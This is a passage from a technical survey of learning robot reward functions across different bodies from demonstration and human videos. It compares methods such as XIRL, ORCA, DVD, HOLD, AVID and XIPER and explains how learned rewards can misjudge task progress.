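| XIRL, mixed runs | 0.61 | 0.75 | Worst, no block near the zone |

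X-RLHF policies tended to push as many blocks as possible in one sweep and then stop, because the X-RLHF reward rose little after the second block. Like the true reward, it was also nearly flat between successes.

The simulator's true reward supplied all the judgements, so they contained no errors. X-RLHF used 5,000 comparisons. XIRL-Buckets needed only about 600 ratings, but a person might struggle to sort videos consistently into 18 levels of quality. Neither method matched XIRL trained on successes, so good demonstrations were still more useful than labels on bad ones.

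### Why a better ranking can train a worse policy

The collapsed XIRL ranked the test runs better than XIRL-Buckets, with a tau of 0.61 against 0.52, but XIRL-Buckets led to a far better policy. The goal classifier also ranked runs better than XIRL-Buckets but led to a worse policy.

Kendall's tau is computed from the total reward of each run in a fixed set, whereas reinforcement learning can also reach states that none of those runs visit. Suppose a reward ranks all 400 test runs perfectly but gives a very high score to a stick in a corner that no test run visits. Its tau is 1, but training will send the stick to that corner. Mattson and colleagues similarly suggest that an error in a small but critical set of states could ruin a policy without changing the ranking much.

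A reward whose sum ranks finished runs well can also give poor guidance within a run. For example, if the reward is correct at the end but falls whenever the stick goes back for another block, it may discourage the movement that the policy has to learn.

The scores on the training bodies suggest that the change of body was not the main difficulty. On mixed data, XIRL's tau was 0.61 for the held-out medium stick, which was higher than for the gripper (0.57) and the short stick (0.57) but lower than for the long stick (0.69). But all the policies were for the medium stick, so the study doesn't show whether the same reward would also have failed on a body from its training data.

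### Optimal transport ignores order

Several methods compute a reward by using optimal transport to match the learner's frames to those of a demonstration. Let d(t, j) be the distance between the embeddings of learner frame t and demonstration frame j, and let A(t, j) be how much of one the plan matches to the other. Every learner frame has the same total weight, and so does every demonstration frame. The plan A minimises the sum of A(t, j) d(t, j), and the reward for learner frame t is

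r_t = −Σ_j A(t, j) d(t, j).

The order of the frames doesn't affect this calculation. If the demonstration shows a cup on the table, in the air and on the shelf, a robot that takes the cup down from the shelf produces the same three scenes in reverse. Every frame has an exact match, so the total cost is zero and the robot gets the highest possible reward for undoing the task. *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (Huey, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar counterexample, in which an agent visits its subgoals in reverse.

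Constraining the order of matches can create other failures. Dynamic time warping requires matches to move forward through both videos, but many learner frames can match one demonstration frame. A robot can therefore wait at an intermediate stage and rush through the rest in its last few frames. TemporalOT allows matches only between frames at similar times. This works when the two videos run at the same speed, but TemporalOT pairs the wrong stages if the demonstration is faster or slower.

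Huey and colleagues propose a reward called ORCA, which measures whether the learner has reached every demonstration frame in order. Let P(t, j) = exp(−λ d(t, j)) measure how well learner frame t matches demonstration frame j. The coverage C(t, j), meaning how well the learner has covered the first j frames by time t, is

C(t, j) = max{ C(t − 1, j), C(t, j − 1) P(t, j) }.

The first term preserves what the learner has already achieved. The second extends the coverage by one stage, but only to the extent that the learner covered the earlier stages. The reward at time t is the coverage of all frames except the last, multiplied by P for the last frame. The learner therefore has to stay at the goal to keep receiving the reward.

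In the cup example, let P be 1 for identical scenes, 0.1 for neighbouring scenes and 0.01 for the table and shelf scenes. A robot that puts the cup on the shelf gets rewards of 0.001, 0.1 and 1. A robot that takes it down gets 0.001, 0.01 and 0.001. Optimal transport gives both robots the same total reward.

Huey and colleagues tested ORCA on ten tasks in the MetaWorld simulator, after speeding up the last four-fifths of each demonstration by a factor of five to ten. They measured performance as the time the learner spent in a successful state, divided by the expert's time in that state. ORCA averaged 0.50, compared with 0.11 for TemporalOT, 0.04 for ordinary optimal transport and 0.01 for time warping. A simple counter that marked each demonstration frame as complete once the learner came close enough to it scored 0.16, higher than the other three baselines.

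ORCA first trains the robot on TemporalOT's reward, then on ORCA's own. Without the first training phase, it scored the same on the altered videos, 0.49, but its score on demonstrations at normal speed fell from 0.57 to 0.33. In one task, the robot went straight to pushing a bottle without picking up the stick it was supposed to use, because the arm had started near the stick and the early stages of the task already received partial credit.

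The demonstrator and learner were the same robot in all these tasks, and Huey and colleagues leave transfer between bodies to future work. Multiplying the matches makes that transfer difficult. If the demonstration contains a stage that the learner can't reach, one factor stays close to zero, and so does every later reward. For example, a short stick learning from a long stick's video may never be able to push three blocks side by side. XIRL measures only the distance to the goal, so it would let the short stick bring the blocks in one at a time, but it also can't enforce an order when the order matters.

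### When one body does two tasks at once

People often use both hands at once, so a single human frame may correspond to several robot frames. *One-Shot Imitation under Mismatched Execution* (Kedia, Dan and colleagues, 2024) shows how this breaks cycle-consistency. For example, a robot moves a kettle and then turns on a light, while the demonstrator does both together. The embedding of the combined action lies between those of the two robot actions. Matching a frame of the robot moving the kettle to the human video and back can therefore end at a frame of the robot turning on the light.

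Kedia and colleagues' method, RHyME, trains a policy instead of a reward. It cuts each robot video into short clips and retrieves the most similar human clip for each one. Joining these human clips gives an artificial human demonstration to pair with the robot's known actions. They compared clips using optimal transport and using cycle-consistency. Optimal transport did better on all three of their simulated datasets, probably because it doesn't need a one-to-one match between frames. It ignores the order of frames, but that matters less here because the robot video fixes the order of the clips, so only the order within each clip is lost.

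In the hardest simulation, the demonstrator was a floating sphere that did two tasks at once. Policies trained with RHyME completed 53% of the demonstrated tasks, compared with 1% for XSkill, which groups human and robot images by visual similarity and depends on their embeddings matching. On a real robot with new combinations of tasks, RHyME completed 67% and XSkill 33%, based on ten human videos of three tasks each. RHyME's advantage was small for combinations that the robot had already practised. These results support comparing clips as a whole, but they don't show that the same distance would work as a reward. A learner trained on that reward could exploit the fact that the distance ignores order.

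### Preferences that progress doesn't capture

Even a perfect measure of progress omits some of what people want. *What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023) changed X-MAGICAL so that a simulated user wanted the agent to avoid a forbidden area, or to push two objects together instead of one at a time. A cycle-consistency reward gave high scores to agents that approached the goal through the forbidden area, because they were making progress.

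Their method, RAPL, trains the embedding on preferences. The user ranks three videos, and training adjusts the embedding so that the best video is closer to the second than to the third, as measured by optimal transport. The reward then compares the learner's behavior with an expert video in this embedding. According to the extended study by Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, the system chooses the closest of ten expert videos.

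For the transfer tests, Tian and colleagues trained the embedding on 150 ranked triplets of short-stick videos, then used it to train a gripper on the avoiding task and a medium stick on the grouping task. Both robots succeeded about as often as policies trained on the true reward, while the cycle-consistency reward and a reward predicted directly from preferences rarely led to success. The medium stick succeeded about 80% of the time on the grouping task, compared with about 60% for the short stick. Keeping two objects together is easier with a longer stick, so the higher rate doesn't mean that the reward was more accurate for the new body, but it does show that the reward let the medium stick benefit from its extra length.

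The comparison with cycle-consistency is less informative than it looks because Tian and colleagues trained that baseline on the short stick alone, while XIRL gets its invariance by aligning videos of several bodies. The preference tasks also include requirements that may not be clear from successful demonstrations alone.

They also transferred a reward from a simulated Franka arm to a simulated Kuka arm, for pushing two objects together. Policies trained with RAPL's reward again succeeded almost as often as those trained with the true reward. The rank correlation between RAPL's reward and the true reward over a video fell from 0.59 on the Franka to 0.47 on the Kuka. For the reward predicted directly from preferences, it fell from 0.38 to 0.31. In the extended study, heat maps showed that this direct predictor relied heavily on the robot arm and the background, while RAPL's embedding relied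 more on the objects and the goal area.

XTriplets, the version that Mattson and colleagues tested, failed on the medium stick despite training on far more triplets. They suggest that it may have failed because their data mixed several bodies and levels of quality, or because they replaced optimal transport with a simple Euclidean distance. The formula they print also compares the distance between the first and second videos with the distance between the second and third, whereas Tian and colleagues measure both distances from the first. Nobody has tested these differences separately, so it is unclear whether RAPL's success depends on its preferences, its distance measure or its use of a single training body.

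## Can everyday human videos teach a robot's reward?

Everyday human videos can teach a reward that speeds up a robot's learning, but the rewards tested so far often respond to the arm's movement instead of its effect on the objects. The alignment methods in the last section train on videos of one task at a time, so somebody has to film or collect videos for each task. Large and varied collections of human video already exist, though. Something-Something V2, for example, has about 220,000 short clips of people performing 174 kinds of action on many different objects, such as "closing something" or "pushing something from left to right".

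### What variety removes and what it leaves

In a collection of everyday human videos, the people, rooms and cameras differ from clip to clip and have little to do with the action. Details such as wallpaper don't help a network tell closing from pushing, so training favours features that clips of the same action share, such as an open object ending up closed. *Learning Reward Functions for Robotic Manipulation by Observing Humans* (Alakuijala, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, 2022) compares this to domain randomisation, in which engineers vary a simulator's settings so widely that the real world resembles one more variation. Similarly, a robot arm might resemble one more unfamiliar hand to a network trained on many people's hands.

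However, every clip shows a human, so the network's output for a gripper may still be arbitrary. Variety among the humans makes invariance to robots more plausible but doesn't guarantee it.

Varying the people and kitchens also leaves the hand's movement correlated with progress on the task. Suppose one reward measures the cup's height and another measures the hand's height. While a person lifts a cup onto a shelf, both heights rise together, so the two rewards rank the frames identically. Clips in which the hand rises without the cup would separate the two rewards, but large human video datasets generally contain only successful demonstrations (Verghese and Atkeson, 2026, *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*).

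### DVD compares videos by task

Chen, Nair and Finn (2021), in *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos*, address the first problem by adding a small number of robot clips. Their Domain-agnostic Video Discriminator, or DVD, estimates whether two videos show the same task. An encoder f turns each video into an embedding, and a similarity network turns two embeddings into a score between 0 and 1:

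R(x, d) = sim( f(x), f(d) )

Chen and colleagues pretrained the encoder on all of Something-Something V2 and then froze it, so only the similarity network learns from the pairs. Each training example has an anchor clip d, a clip d⁺ of the same task and a clip d⁻ of a different task. The loss is

−log R(d, d⁺) − log( 1 − R(d, d⁻) ).

The labels come from the action categories of the human dataset and from the known task of each robot clip. Because human clips far outnumber robot clips, the sampling balances them. The anchor is a robot clip half the time. If the anchor's task has both kinds of clip, its match is equally likely to be a human or a robot clip. The mixed pairs train the network to give a high score when a clip of a hand closing a drawer is paired with a clip of a gripper closing one. This matches the two domains by task, which domain confusion doesn't do, but it doesn't match them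 by progress within the task.

Chen and colleagues control a robot by planning with a model that predicts future images, as Hu and colleagues do. In simulation, the model predicts a video for each of 100 random action sequences, DVD scores each video against one of a person doing the task, and the robot executes one of the five best sequences, chosen at random. The prediction model needs its own robot data, but nobody has to supervise the collection. Chen and colleagues recorded 10,000 episodes of random movement in each simulated scene and about 75 hours on the real robot.

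### New scenes and new tasks

The simulated robot arm had to close a drawer, turn a faucet to the right and push a cup towards a coffee machine. DVD trained on 120 robot clips of each task, together with human clips of 3 to 12 kinds of action. The test scenes introduced new colours, a new camera position and a new arrangement of objects, each change adding to the last. Adding human clips raised the average success rate by about 20 percentage points over robot clips alone, even when the robot-only version received a robot demonstration to compare against. With only 20 robot clips per task, performance was slightly lower.

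Chen and colleagues also tested Concept2Robot, an earlier reward that uses a classifier trained only on human clips. It did at least 20 points worse than DVD on average, and the robot often pushed the cup away regardless of the task. This supports the objection that variety among humans is not enough, although the two rewards also differ in other ways. For example, Concept2Robot doesn't compare the robot with a demonstration.

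For the test on new tasks, the similarity network was trained on no human or robot clips of the three target tasks. Its robot clips showed the arm opening the drawer, moving an object from right to left, and moving nothing. The table gives success rates in the original scene.

| Training clips for the similarity network | Close drawer | Turn faucet | Push cup | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 20% | 9% | 32% | 20% |
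| Robot only, compared with a human video | 67% | 1% | 30% | 33% |
| Robot only, compared with a robot video | 29% | 24% | 28% | 27% |
| Robot and 3 human actions | 66% | 19% | 40% | 42% |
| Robot and 6 human actions | 59% | 17% | 56% | 44% |
| Robot and 9 human actions | 58% | 53% | 55% | 55% |
| Robot and 12 human actions | 32% | 49% | 57% | 46% |

Human clips helped most with the faucet and the cup but never improved on the robot-only reward for closing the drawer, a difference the averages obscure. Chen and colleagues suspect that the robot-only reward sent the arm to the same area whatever the demonstration showed, which would explain its scores of 67% on the drawer and 1% on the faucet. The tasks were new only to the similarity network, because the frozen encoder had already been trained on the whole human dataset.

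Chen and colleagues tested DVD on a real WidowX arm. They trained it with 80 robot clips of each of two tasks, filmed with a file cabinet in the scene, and replaced the cabinet with a toy kitchen for the test. With human clips of six actions added, the robot closed the kitchen door in 13 of 20 trials and did a new task, pushing a tissue box to the left, in 14 of 20. With robot clips alone, the best results were 5 and 8, and random actions succeeded 5 times on each task. With human clips of 2, 9 or 12 actions, the robot succeeded in 7 to 11 of 20 trials. Human video helped fairly consistently, but the size of the benefit is uncertain, and 20 trials are too few to show that six actions is the best number.

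### Recognising an activity and judging its completion

DVD's training objective never asks how much of a task a video completes. Each training example contains one matching and one non-matching pair, so for a demonstration of task k the best possible score is

R*(x) = p(x | k) / ( p(x | k) + p(x | other tasks) )

where p(x | k) is the probability of seeing clip x among the training clips of task k. It has the same form as the best discriminator in adversarial imitation.

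Suppose 60% of the clips of closing a drawer show it shut completely, 20% show it stopping halfway, and neither kind of clip occurs in any other task. The formula gives both kinds the maximum score of 1. If 5% of the clips from other tasks look like the half-shut drawer, the score for half-shut clips falls to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.05) = 0.8. The score depends on how distinctive a clip is of its activity, which may not increase with progress. For a failure that never occurs in training, such as a gripper missing the handle and pulling back, both probabilities are zero, so the formula doesn't determine a score.

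DVD probably trains on some clips that stop before the task is complete, because it samples random segments of 20 to 40 frames from videos that average about 45 frames. These partial clips keep the same label as the full video.

Some of the labels depend on the outcome. The 15 human actions that Chen and colleagues used include "poking something so lightly it doesn't move" and "pushing something so that it slightly moves". Training on these categories can teach the network to distinguish touching an object from moving it, because the two are labeled as different tasks. But someone would need to supply such a category for every kind of failure that matters.

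DVD may still work well in planning because the planner only has to find a good sequence among 100 random ones, most of which may do nothing useful. The simulated tasks also required little precision. The drawer started 0.07 units open and counted as closed below 0.05, so the robot didn't have to shut it fully. The real kitchen door had to close completely, which makes the 13 successes stronger evidence. Chen and colleagues didn't use the score to train a policy by reinforcement learning, which would have been more likely to exploit the score's errors. A direct test would score videos of one task that stop at different stages. Their published examples instead compare successes with predictions that don't complete the task, such as a door that stays open.

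Accuracy at telling tasks apart was also a poor guide to control. The robot-only version reached 99% accuracy on its validation clips, and the version with 12 human actions reached 89%, but the second led to better robot control on average. The two accuracies aren't directly comparable, because the human clips made the second version's classification problem harder.

### HOLD predicts the time to a goal

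Alakuijala and colleagues train on videos of people without any robot data, and their reward does vary within a task. Their method, Human Offline Learned Distances (HOLD), estimates how long a competent person would take to get from the scene in one image to the scene in another. They assume people in the videos take roughly the shortest route. The robot may be slower than the human, as long as scenes further from the goal for the human are also further for the robot.

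The first version, HOLD-R, predicts the time directly. For every frame o_t of a clip and every later frame, it minimises

( d(o_t, o_{t+δ}) − δ )²

where δ is the number of frames between them. Any later frame can serve as the goal, so a clip of 45 frames gives 990 pairs. Because the order of the two images matters, HOLD-R can represent a task that is quick in one direction and slow in the other, such as knocking a cup off a shelf and putting it back.

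The second version, HOLD-C, trains an embedding with a single-camera form of the time-contrastive loss. The loss pulls together the embeddings of frames within 0.2 seconds of each other and pushes apart those of frames more than 0.4 seconds apart. The distance between two embeddings then serves as a proxy for the time between their frames, but it is the same whichever frame comes first.

For a new robot task, someone provides an image g of the finished scene from the robot's camera. The learned part of the reward is

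r(o) = −max( 0, d(o, g) − d(g, g) ) / T

where T sets the scale. Subtracting d(g, g) corrects for clips in which the person finishes and then waits, which can make the predicted time between two finished scenes greater than zero. The simulator adds a reward of 1 when the task succeeds.

With both rewards, a simulated arm learned to push a puck to a target in 80,000 steps, compared with 800,000 for the success reward alone. In drawer opening, HOLD-C led to better performance after 150,000 steps than the success reward did after 2.75 million. The drawer task needed a second goal image, showing the gripper in the handle, and this extra information may explain some of the gain. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because a reward based on pixel distance didn't reliably teach the task.

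HOLD made little difference on the three tasks that Chen and colleagues used. The arm learned them quickly from the success reward alone, and even a reward computed from the true positions of the robot and objects was only slightly faster. HOLD could also teach the arm to close the drawer without the success reward, in about 22,000 steps. The human dataset has 62 clips of people closing drawers but none of anyone pushing a faucet to the right, so the small gain on the faucet task suggests that the learned distance isn't limited to combinations of action and object seen in training.

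The puck task exposed a weakness that variety in the videos can't remove. Without the success reward, the policy quickly learned to put the arm where it was in the goal image and ignored the puck. The policy failed in a similar way on the drawer task when it had only one goal image. Alakuijala and colleagues explain that arm position predicts elapsed time very well, so a network trained to predict time can rely on it too heavily.

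This error is hard to detect from human videos. For both HOLD-R and HOLD-C, the network that ordered the frames of held-out human clips more accurately was less effective for training the robot. A reward that follows the hand can score well on human clips because the hand usually moves the object.

### Robot clips or a success signal

The two methods avoid different costs.

| | DVD | HOLD |
|---|---|---|
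| Robot clips to train the reward | 20 to 120 per task in simulation, 80 on the real arm | None |
| Task labels | For every human and robot clip | None for the distance training, though HOLD-R's main network had used them in pretraining |
| How a person specifies the task | One human video | One or more goal images from the robot's camera |
| What control requires | A video prediction model trained on random robot movement | Trial and error, usually with a reward for success |

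HOLD's goal image is harder to supply than a human video, because someone has to arrange the finished scene in front of the robot. If the arm is in the picture, its position becomes part of the apparent goal. On a physical robot, the success reward is a larger requirement than the goal image, because a sensor or another model has to recognise success, which is much of what the learned reward was supposed to do. When a success reward is available, HOLD's distance can help even if it misjudges whether the task is complete, because it only has to bring the robot close enough to succeed sometimes.

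### Later tests with real robots

*PROGRESSOR* (Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained a progress model on 1.29 million frames of people working in their kitchens, filmed with wearable cameras. Given a starting image, a current image and a goal image, the model predicts how far the current image is between the start and the goal. It also estimates its uncertainty, and higher uncertainty lowers the reward. The paper used this model on a real UR5 arm without further training on robot images.

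For each of four tasks, a policy was trained to copy 20 successful and 20 failed robot demonstrations. Each frame was weighted by exp(0.1r), where r is its reward, so a frame with a reward higher by 1 counted about 10% more. On all four tasks, these policies succeeded more often than policies trained with equal weights or with R3M or VIP, two other rewards pretrained on human video. The advantage was largest for pushing a block and for picking up and placing a cup.

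The failed demonstrations make this a better test than one with successes alone, but they don't fully establish whether the reward tracks the object or only the arm. The robot stopped halfway in the failed block demonstrations, and it missed the cup and stayed there in the failed cup ones. A reward that followed only the arm could also rank these below the successes. The policy also learned from a fixed set of recordings, so it couldn't reach new scenes in which the reward was too high.

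*TimeRewarder* (2025), which also bases its reward on temporal distance, needed a little robot data alongside human videos. It reports better learning on three simulated tasks with 20 human videos and one robot demonstration per task. The human videos showed real-world copies of the simulated tasks, so they were also less varied than everyday footage.

Verghese and Atkeson gave a human-video reward a harder test by having a real Franka arm practise with it. The reward was VIP, which scores an image by its distance from a goal image in an embedding trained on everyday first-person video. The robot started with a policy copied from 10 demonstrations, then practised for 100 episodes, which took 60 to 90 minutes. Practice with VIP's reward lowered average success from 45% to 23% at opening a microwave, from 45% to 8% at folding a cloth and from 40% to 22% at wiping a counter.

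A reward based on predicted object motion improved the robot on all three tasks, so the practice procedure was not the only cause. That reward had the advantage of being trained on human videos of the specific task, while VIP is a general model. VIP's results also varied a lot across the three runs on the microwave task, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points.

In one failed episode, the gripper missed the microwave's handle but pulled back as if it had grasped it. VIP still gave some positive reward, although the door hadn't moved. In one run of the cloth task, the robot learned to skip the first corner, move straight to the opposite one and stop there. Its arm was then in roughly the position shown in the goal image, but the cloth was still unfolded. In simulation, with 300,000 steps of practice instead of about 15,000, VIP matched a hand-written reward on opening a cabinet but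 did worse on the microwave. More practice may therefore help a robot get past such errors, but that much practice is hard to do on a physical robot.

In *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend testing progress rewards on failed attempts and on recoveries, in which the robot must undo earlier actions before continuing. They also caution that good results with feedback learned from robot data don't show that feedback learned from human video would help as much. General-purpose reward models such as *RynnValue* (2026) are trained on mixed collections of trajectories, so their results can't settle that question either.

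## Does removing or repainting the demonstrator's body help?

Editing the demonstrator's body out of the video can help a reward transfer, but the measured gains for rewards are modest, and the editing can erase the evidence that the task succeeded. The editing is meant to fix rewards that follow the arm instead of the cup, either by making the arm look the same in the human and robot footage or by removing it from both.

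### Three kinds of edit

An image is g(b, w, v), where b is the body, w the world and v the viewpoint. Translation turns a human frame into g(b_R, w, v), the same scene with a robot in place of the person. Erasure removes the agent from both human and robot footage, leaving g(∅, w, v), a scene with no agent in it. The marker strategy also hides or erases the agent in both kinds of footage, then draws a neutral symbol, such as a dot, where the end of the arm was. When a hand lifts a cup, the translated frame shows a gripper holding it, the erased frame shows a floating cup, and the marked frame shows a floating cup with a dot beside it.

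If erasure were perfect, b would no longer affect the edited image, so any reward computed from that image would be invariant to the body. Perfect erasure would also match human and robot frames at each level of progress, which domain confusion cannot guarantee. Translation removes only the difference in appearance, so the arm's position can still influence the reward. The marker strategy is designed to keep that information. None of the three edits changes the viewpoint, so the human and robot cameras still need similar positions.

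All of this assumes that the edit doesn't change w. That is hard to enforce because there is usually no photo of the correct result, which would show the robot at exactly the same point in the task, or the same moment without the hand.

### How translation can change the scene

CycleGAN, a widely used translation method, learns from unpaired images. One network, G, turns human images into robot images, and another, F, turns robot images into human ones. Each domain has a discriminator that learns to tell real images from translated ones, and G and F train to fool it. They also minimise a cycle loss,

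E[ ‖x − F(G(x))‖₁ + ‖y − G(F(y))‖₁ ]

where x is a human image, y is a robot image and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between pixels. Translating an image and translating it back should return the original.

Neither the discriminators nor the cycle loss forces the translation to preserve the cup's position. The discriminators only match the marginal distributions of pixel images, so the translation can still swap success and failure when both are equally common. The cycle loss is also zero if G moves every cup to the other position and F moves it back.

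Deleting a small object is a more likely mistake than a complete swap. An object of 40 pixels takes up about 1% of a 64 × 64 image, so deleting it adds little to the cycle loss. If the robot footage never shows a cup on the shelf, the discriminator can recognise every correct translation of a success as a fake, which can encourage the deletion.

### AVID turns translated frames into stage classifiers

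Smith, Dhawan and colleagues (2019), in *AVID*, guarded against this by varying the robot footage. The robot moved at random, and between recordings a person put the cup in its gripper, moved the cup or opened the drawer.

1. Train CycleGAN on the robot footage, 20 or 30 human demonstrations and a few hundred images of a person moving without attempting the task.
2. Choose the frames in the human videos where each stage of the task ends, and translate them into robot images.
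3. Train a classifier for each stage, with its translated frames as successes and all other robot images as failures. The reward is the logarithm of the predicted probability of success.
4. Let the robot plan towards the current stage. If the classifier's probability exceeds 0.8, a person presses a key to confirm or reject the success. Otherwise the robot uses the previous stage's classifier to go back and try again.
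5. Retrain the classifiers on the new images, including the rejected ones.

A real Sawyer arm succeeded in 8 of 10 trials of a coffee-making task and took a cup out of a closed drawer in 7 of 10. In the coffee task, it had to pick up the cup, put it in the machine and reach a point within 5 cm above the button, from which a programmed movement could press it. Copying demonstrations that a person gave by remote control succeeded 9 times on the coffee task and 4 times on the drawer task.

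The translations contained visible errors, such as a displaced gripper and a deformed cup. The person's key presses, 131 for coffee and 126 for the drawer, helped correct for these errors by supplying real robot images with true labels. The results therefore measure translation combined with human correction, and don't show how well the translated images would have worked alone.

Smith and colleagues also trained a policy on whole translated videos instead of selected frames, and it never completed either task. They attribute this failure partly to artefacts in the translated videos. But the same imitation algorithm also completed neither task when it learned from real robot videos, so the artefacts were at most part of the reason.

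### Learning by Watching reduces the frame to keypoints

A comparison by Xiong, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning by Watching*, gives a rough idea of how much translating the images lowers success rates. They reproduced AVID's reward as a classifier trained on translated goal images, and trained another classifier on real robot goal images. Their own method needs one human video of the task. The table gives success rates over ten trials with simulated robots. The "coffee" task is to move a cup under the coffee machine's outlet.

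| Reward | Demonstrations | Reach | Push | Slide | Close drawer | Coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, real robot images | 35 robot videos | 100% | 100% | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Classifier, translated images | 15 human videos | 100% | 60% | 0% | 50% | 40% |
| Learning by Watching | 1 human video | 100% | 100% | 80% | 80% | 70% |

The classifier averaged 70% with real images and 50% with translated ones, although the different numbers of videos may explain part of the gap. In the translated pushing videos, the robot's pose didn't match the person's, and a red cube disappeared, so the classifier couldn't learn where the cube should end up from the images that lacked it.

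Learning by Watching translates human frames with MUNIT, which splits an image into a content code and a style code. The translation combines the human frame's content with the robot footage's style. A second network, Transporter, then reduces each translated frame to a few keypoints. It learns the keypoints by copying the features around them from one frame into another and trying to rebuild the first frame, so they tend to land on whatever moves. In the paper's experiments, the keypoints marked the arm and the object. The reward uses only their coordinates, so smudged textures affect it less, but keypoints can't recover an object that the translation has deleted.

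Let z_t be the learner's keypoints at time t and z_p those of frame p in the translated demonstration. The reward is

r_t = −λ₁ min_p ‖z_t − z_p‖ − λ₂ min_q ‖(z_{t+1} − z_t) − (z_{q+1} − z_q)‖.

The first term compares positions and the second compares movements from one frame to the next. Each uses its own best-matching frame from the video. The first term therefore doesn't penalize a robot that stays where the demonstration began, and the second doesn't either if the person paused anywhere in the video.

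The method did better than the classifier that used real robot images, so cleaner translation can't explain its whole advantage. Its reward guides the robot through the entire demonstration, while the classifiers only recognise the end. Xiong and colleagues also kept the object and target in fixed positions, which makes copying the arm's path more effective. They warn that translation-based methods need the human and robot arms to have similar poses, and may do poorly with more natural human movement.

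### Erasing both agents

In video inpainting, a segmentation model marks the agent's pixels and a second model replaces them, either by copying from frames where that part of the scene was visible or by predicting it from what similar scenes look like. *Look Ma, No Hands! Agent-Environment Factorization of Egocentric Videos* (Chang, Prakash and Gupta, 2023) combines both approaches, using three earlier frames about 0.75 seconds apart and a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise.

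Chang and colleagues trained the model to restore regions they had covered with hand-shaped masks, so the true pixels were known. It restored them more accurately than a model that used only the current frame. But the test clips contained no hands, so nobody was holding the objects under the masks. A real hand hides the object it is moving. If the fingers close completely around a key on the table, the model may copy the key from an earlier frame back onto the table while the hand is still there. Once the hand has carried the key away, the model may fill the hand's region with background, so the key is missing from the video.

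The errors are therefore likely to occur where accuracy matters most for the reward. For this reason, *DexStitch* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026), which converts human videos into training data for a robot hand, copies the object's pixels from the original frame. This preserves the visible part of the object but can't recover what the fingers covered.

*Human-to-Robot Imitation in the Wild* (Bahl, Gupta and Pathak, 2022) presents WHIRL, a system that bases its reward on videos with the person and the robot erased. WHIRL first uses a single human video to guess what the person is trying to do. The robot tries variations of that guess, and WHIRL compares videos of its attempts with the human video after inpainting has removed the person and the robot. Bahl and colleagues report success on 20 real manipulation tasks outside the laboratory. The initial guess and the exploration method also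 contributed, so this result doesn't show how much erasure helped.

*VIEW* (2024) describes an attempt to rebuild WHIRL from its publication because no public implementation was available. The inpainting network left parts of the robot in several frames, even after fine-tuning on 400 images of that robot. The robot often got stuck far from the object because different attempts received similar rewards. The rebuilt version served as a baseline for a competing method, and the original system may have worked better.

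Better inpainting would solve only part of the problem, because even perfect erasure of the arm hides its progress toward an object. If the gripper stops 1 cm short of the cup in one attempt and 30 cm short in another, both edited videos show the same untouched cup on a table. The two attempts must then receive the same reward, although the first came much closer to a grasp.

### The most direct test of an edited reward

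Chang and colleagues tried to restore that information with a marker. They erased the agent and placed a green dot at the highest point of its outline, for both hands and grippers. When the camera is on a person's head, the arm usually enters the image from below, so this point is near the fingers. When the camera faces a robot, the highest point might be its elbow or shoulder instead.

They trained a network to predict progress from a single image, using clips of people opening drawers (348 clips), cupboards (419) and fridges (261) in their home kitchens. Progress ran from 0 at the start of each clip to 1 at its end. For the test, a person wearing a head camera did the same tasks with a grabber tool, which looks like a simple robot gripper. The test set had 10 recordings for drawers, 10 for cupboards and 5 for fridges. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation between the predicted progress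 and the order of the frames, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no association.

| Input to the reward | Drawer | Cupboard | Fridge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original frames | 0.507 | 0.507 | 0.660 | 0.558 |
| Agent erased | 0.574 | 0.570 | 0.671 | 0.605 |
| Agent erased, dot added | 0.585 | 0.582 | 0.676 | 0.614 |

Most of the correlation was present without any editing. Erasing the agent raised the average correlation by 0.047, and adding the dot raised it by another 0.009. The order was the same for all three tasks, but with only 25 recordings, the dot's effect could easily be due to chance.

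The test also can't distinguish a reward that tracks the drawer from one that tracks the arm. Because the correct answer is the order of the frames, any cue that changes steadily through a recording improves the score. The dot moves towards the handle and then back, so it may supply the same shortcut as the arm position in HOLD. Erasure doesn't remove the head camera's movement either, and a person opening a fridge may lean or step in a predictable way.

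A small experiment trained a real Stretch robot to open a drawer. The robot reached for the handle, closed its gripper and pulled back, and only had to learn how far to reach. The reward was the sum of the predicted progress at the grasp and after the pull. Training with the erased-and-dotted images led to higher success rates than training with the original or erased-only images. This is evidence that the ranking carried over to learning, but the policy chose only a single number, so it had few ways to exploit mistakes in the reward.

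Inpainting was also slow, taking 13.6 seconds per image. The drawer task needed two images per trial, or about 27 seconds of processing, but scoring a 100-frame video would take about 23 minutes.

### Translating the learner instead

Yang, Zu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model*, reverse the direction of the translation. Their system, XIPER, converts each of the learner's frames into the expert's domain. A model trained only on expert videos then judges how likely the converted frame is, given the 16 before it:

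r_t = ln p( T(o_t) | T(o_{t−16}), …, T(o_{t−1}) )

Training the translation network T requires only random movements from both domains. Both networks stay fixed while the policy learns, which avoids the instability of adversarial rewards. The robot also receives a bonus for exploring.

The reversal changes where translation errors matter. AVID translates a limited set of human frames, which a person can inspect before training. XIPER must translate whatever the learner does, including scenes that random movement never produced. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this could limit XIPER in long tasks that require precision.

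The XIPER experiments used simulated bodies, with eight tasks in which the agent's colour changed from orange to grey and three in which its body was thicker than the expert's. XIPER scored higher than the baselines on most tasks, averaged over three runs. The same video-prediction reward without translation worked reasonably well with the new colour but performed much worse when the body changed. A version of third-person imitation with domain confusion did poorly in both cases, even with the same modern reinforcement learning algorithm as XIPER.

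Yang and colleagues also deliberately trained worse translators and measured their quality with FID, which compares the overall distributions of two sets of images. A moderate loss of quality did no harm on some walking and running tasks but caused complete failure at balancing a pole on a cart, where a small error in the pole's angle changes the state used to compute the reward. FID also stays the same if translated images are swapped with one another, so a good score doesn't show that the translation preserved task progress.

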